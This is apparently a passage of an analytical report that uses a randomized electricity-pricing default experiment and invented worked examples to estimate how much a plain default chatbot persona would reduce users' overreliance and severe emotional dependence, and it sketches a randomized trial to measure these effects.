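The supplier invited 9,190 randomly chosen households to join the plan, and followed up with letters, door hangers and phone calls. It enrolled another 846 automatically and told them they could leave by phone or online. A control group stayed on ordinary prices. About 20% of the invited households joined, while 96% of the automatically enrolled ones were still on the plan when it began. At the end of the second summer, 89% of those who hadn't moved house remained.

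| Group | On the plan at the start | Average cut in use during the expensive hours |
|---|---|---|
| Invited to opt in | 20.1% | 0.129 kW |
| Enrolled automatically | 96.0% | 0.305 kW |

These averages cover every household in a group, including those not on the plan. Because the supplier assigned households at random, both groups should contain the same share of active choosers, who would join under either arrangement. The automatic group's extra enrolment, and its extra saving, must come from passive customers. Their own response is the difference in savings divided by the difference in enrolment:

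(0.305 − 0.129) / (0.960 − 0.201) ≈ 0.23 kW

Active choosers cut their use by 0.66 kW, so passive customers responded about a third as much. Between the two summers, passive customers' response grew from 0.19 to 0.31 kW, while active choosers' fell from 0.71 to 0.59 kW. The paper's introduction says passive customers responded about half as much, which fits only the second summer.

Passive customers responded less to a milder plan, which charged 27 cents every weekday from 4 to 7 pm, saving only a tenth to a fifth as much as active choosers. But the supplier had warned the people it invited to join that they might have to wait until 2014, so those who joined may have been unusually keen.

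On the 75-cent plan, automatic enrolment saved more than twice as much electricity per household as invitations did, because so many customers were passive.

### What the calculation assumes

Random assignment ensures that the two groups are alike, but the calculation also assumes that nobody would join when invited but leave when enrolled automatically, and that households don't influence one another. The offer must also change people's behaviour only by putting them on the plan. An active chooser, for example, must respond the same way whether she signed up or was enrolled automatically.

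That last assumption is doubtful for personas, because people may trust a persona more if they chose it.

Responding to a price also takes effort that responding to style does not. A passive electricity customer saves nothing unless she remembers the expensive hours and turns down the air conditioning. In a survey after the experiment, only 60% of automatically enrolled respondents showed that they understood their prices, compared with about 85% of those who had opted in. An assistant's style is present in every reply, and warmth may influence people who don't notice it. Passive users might therefore respond to style about as much as anyone else, and there is no good reason to apply Sacramento's one-third figure to them.

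### A thousand invented users

When a company replaces a warm default with a plain one, active choosers keep the persona they would have had anyway. Only passive users change setting, so:

change in the average = share of users who are passive × effect of style on passive users

As an invented example, suppose that 150 of an assistant's 1,000 users would always choose the human-like persona, 50 would always choose the plain one, and 800 would keep whichever is the default. The estimate of style's effect comes from the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, where a typical participant had a 53% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the warm chatbot and a 35% chance with the neutral one.

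| Users | Wrong answers accepted, warm default | Wrong answers accepted, plain default |
|---|---|---|
| 150 who always choose human-like | 53% | 53% |
| 50 who always choose plain | 35% | 35% |
| 800 passive users | 53% | 35% |
| All 1,000 | 52.1% | 37.7% |

The average falls by 14.4 points (0.8 × 18). If style had half the effect, the average would fall by 7.2 points.

Even the lower figure is probably too high. An ordinary friendly assistant is less warm than the warm chatbot in the experiment, so it would probably differ from a plain one by only a few points.

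The passive share may also be too high. It equals the difference that a default makes to the share of people who use a setting. That difference was 76 percentage points in Sacramento, but 39 in Allcott and colleagues' model of search engines and 27 on average in the yes-or-no choices that Jachimowicz and colleagues collected. Chatbot users can also switch at any time, whereas Sacramento's supplier stopped accepting new customers once the plan began, so its passive share includes anyone who would have joined later.

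The table shows how far acceptance of wrong answers would fall, in percentage points, with different assumptions.

| Passive share | Style effect of 18 points | Style effect of 9 points | Style effect of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (the invented example) | 14.4 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| 39% (search engines) | 7.0 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 27% (average default) | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The right-hand column is the most realistic for a company whose assistant is ordinarily friendly. Its users would accept one or two fewer of every hundred wrong answers. If the assistant is wrong once in twenty replies, that is one or two fewer wrong answers accepted in every 2,000 replies. Users might also reject a few more right answers, though the evidence for that is weaker.

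### Severe dependence

For severe harm, it matters much more who the passive users are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the human-like persona makes 2% of the 150 people who always choose it severely dependent, but only 0.1% of the 800 passive users. Suppose also that the plain persona makes nobody dependent. The expected number of cases is then:

- warm default: 150 × 0.02 + 800 × 0.001 = 3.8
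- plain default: 150 × 0.02 = 3.0

The plain default prevents about a fifth of the cases. If the plain persona only halved passive users' risk, the default would prevent about a tenth.

A plain default would cut severe dependence by about a fifth and total acceptance of wrong answers by just over a quarter. But that total includes many wrong answers that people would also accept from a plain assistant, which changing the style can't prevent. Of the 950 people who would have the human-like style under a warm default, 800 are passive, so the plain default prevents 84% of the extra wrong answers accepted because of that style, but only 21% of the severe dependence. A plain default could therefore remove most of the mild overreliance that the human-like style causes and still miss most of the people the style harms badly.

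This depends on how concentrated the risk is. If severe dependence is k times as common among people who always choose the human-like persona as among passive users who have it, the default prevents this share of cases:

800 / (800 + 150k)

| k | Severe cases prevented |
|---|---|
| 20 (the invented example) | 21% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 2.7 | 66% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 91% |

A k of 20 is high. In the American overdraft data, frequent overdrafters were about 2.7 times as common among accounts that had opted in as among the rest, and at that ratio a plain default would prevent two-thirds of severe cases. Emotional dependence may be more concentrated among people who opt in than overdrafts are, though, because wanting the assistant's company is part of the dependence.

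The default would reduce severe harm more than mild overreliance if passive users were at greater risk, perhaps because they understand chatbots less well. The same could happen if style hardly affected passive users' judgement. For example, if warmth raised the share of wrong answers accepted by 40 percentage points among the 150 but by only 2 points among the 800 passive users, the default would prevent 21% of the extra errors. If severe cases followed the overdraft ratio, it would prevent a much larger share of them.

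In the original example, a warning that kept 50 of the 150 on the plain persona would prevent one case, if those 50 were as much at risk as the other 100. Moving all 800 passive users by changing the default would prevent 0.8. However, there is little sign that warnings deter the people at greatest risk.

The example's rates are also high. They imply that 0.38% of users would become severely dependent under a warm default. That is more than twice the 0.15% that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for heightened attachment, which is a much broader category. Lower rates wouldn't change the proportion of cases prevented if k stayed the same.

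### Effects outside the formula

The formula assumes that users get the persona they set, but they can restore the warmth by asking for it in conversation. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, describes a user who wanted a familiar character back, with its usual wording, emojis and excited punctuation. Any user can request these in one sentence. Some users also have a lot of practice at prompting. According to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), an analysis of 1,482 posts about the loss of GPT-4o, users had put considerable time into learning the model's quirks and developing ways to prompt it.

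If the assistant turned warm in a random tenth of passive users' conversations, the new default would still reduce accepted errors by about 13 points, instead of 14.4. But much of the protection against dependence could disappear if that tenth were the conversations in which people were most upset.

A new default could also lead some people to leave. Suppose 40 of the 800 passive users (5%) find the plain assistant dull and move to a companion app, where 2% of them become severely dependent. That adds 0.8 cases and cancels the default's entire benefit, though the company's own records would still show an improvement.

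Nobody knows how many people would switch to another app. Some may also get around a restriction without switching. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025, but *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes its age checks as weak and cites anecdotal evidence that young people still get in.

A default can also act as advice. Fowlie and colleagues expected only about half of the automatically enrolled households to stay on their plans. Many more stayed, which they suggest may be partly because customers trusted the supplier. A plain default from a trusted company might make some of the 150 reconsider, which would prevent more harm than the formula predicts.

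The advice could also backfire if people took "plain" to mean "reliable" and checked the persona's answers less. Suppose this made the 850 people on the plain persona 5 points more likely to accept a wrong answer. The average would rise by 4.25 points, which is more than the 2.4-point benefit. A company would do well to describe the plain persona as less personal, not as safer or more accurate.

### A trial that would measure the inputs

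A company could randomly give new adult accounts a warm or a plain default, offer both groups the same style menu, and use the Sacramento calculation to measure the share of passive users, who keep whichever default they are given, and the default's effect on them. It would have to count requests for a different tone as well as changes to the setting.

Those two groups would show how many of the people who turn on the human-like persona become dependent, but not how many of them would have become dependent on a plain assistant anyway. To find out, researchers have to give some people who choose the persona a plain assistant instead.

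A trial design from clinical research would help test whether people trust a chatbot persona more because they picked it. In *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials*, Walter, Turner and colleagues (2017) describe a trial that randomly assigns patients to one of two groups. Patients in one group may choose their treatment, and those in the other are given one at random. Patients in the choosing group who have no preference are also given one at random, and in one example they made up 69% of that group. As *Examining the influence of treatment preferences on attrition, adherence and outcomes* explains, comparing people who chose a treatment with people who got the same one at random shows what the preference contributes.

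A full trial could combine both designs.

| Group of new users | What happens at sign-up | What the group adds |
|---|---|---|
| Warm default | They get the human-like persona and can change it | A comparison for the plain default |
| Plain default | They get the plain persona and can change it | The passive share, and the effect of style on passive users |
| Choice | They pick a persona, or get one at random if they have no preference | How many people want each persona, and how they differ |
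| Assignment | They state a preference, then get a persona at random | The effect of style on people who want the human-like persona |

Only the last two groups should be asked about personas at sign-up, because the question would make passive users think about a setting they would otherwise ignore.

A company would probably want to test a moderately warm persona too, since attachment peaked at moderate warmth in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but a third option would make the analysis harder. In *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs*, Kaji (2026) proves that with three or more options, ordinary random assignment can't isolate the effect of one option against another if people may switch, even under strong assumptions about how they switch. Kaji proposes asking people for their favourite and then assigning options at random with slightly better odds for that favourite, for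 example 40% against 30% for each of the other two. The better odds give people a reason to answer honestly. Anyone who rejects their assigned option may switch only to their stated favourite.

Researchers could measure overreliance by occasionally asking consenting users factual questions and planting harmless errors in the assistant's answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, offers a scheme for grading dependence. Dependence is moderate when a user gives human support a lower priority and severe when she refuses alternatives entirely. Heavy use alone doesn't count. Researchers would also have to survey people who stopped using the assistant, or they would miss anyone who had moved to a companion app.

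The two harms require trials of very different sizes. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, these are the approximate numbers for a comparison of the two defaults:

| Change to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted fall from 52.1% to 37.7% | 180 |
| Wrong answers accepted fall from 52.1% to 49.7% | 6,800 |
| Severe dependence falls from 3.8 to 3.0 per 1,000 | 83,000 |

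The first two rows assume that each person answers one question. If severe dependence were ten times rarer, the last figure would rise to more than 800,000. Academic researchers could run the first two comparisons, but they would need a large AI company's cooperation for the last.

At the example's rates, about 315 of the 83,000 people with the warm default would become severely dependent. Most of them would have had a warm assistant even without the trial, but the researchers would be watching them become dependent. The researchers would need a plan for helping them and an independent board able to stop the trial early.

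The trial should also last at least a year, because people who passively accept a default may respond more over time. In the Sacramento experiment, passive customers were only a quarter as responsive as active choosers in the first summer, but about half as responsive by the next.
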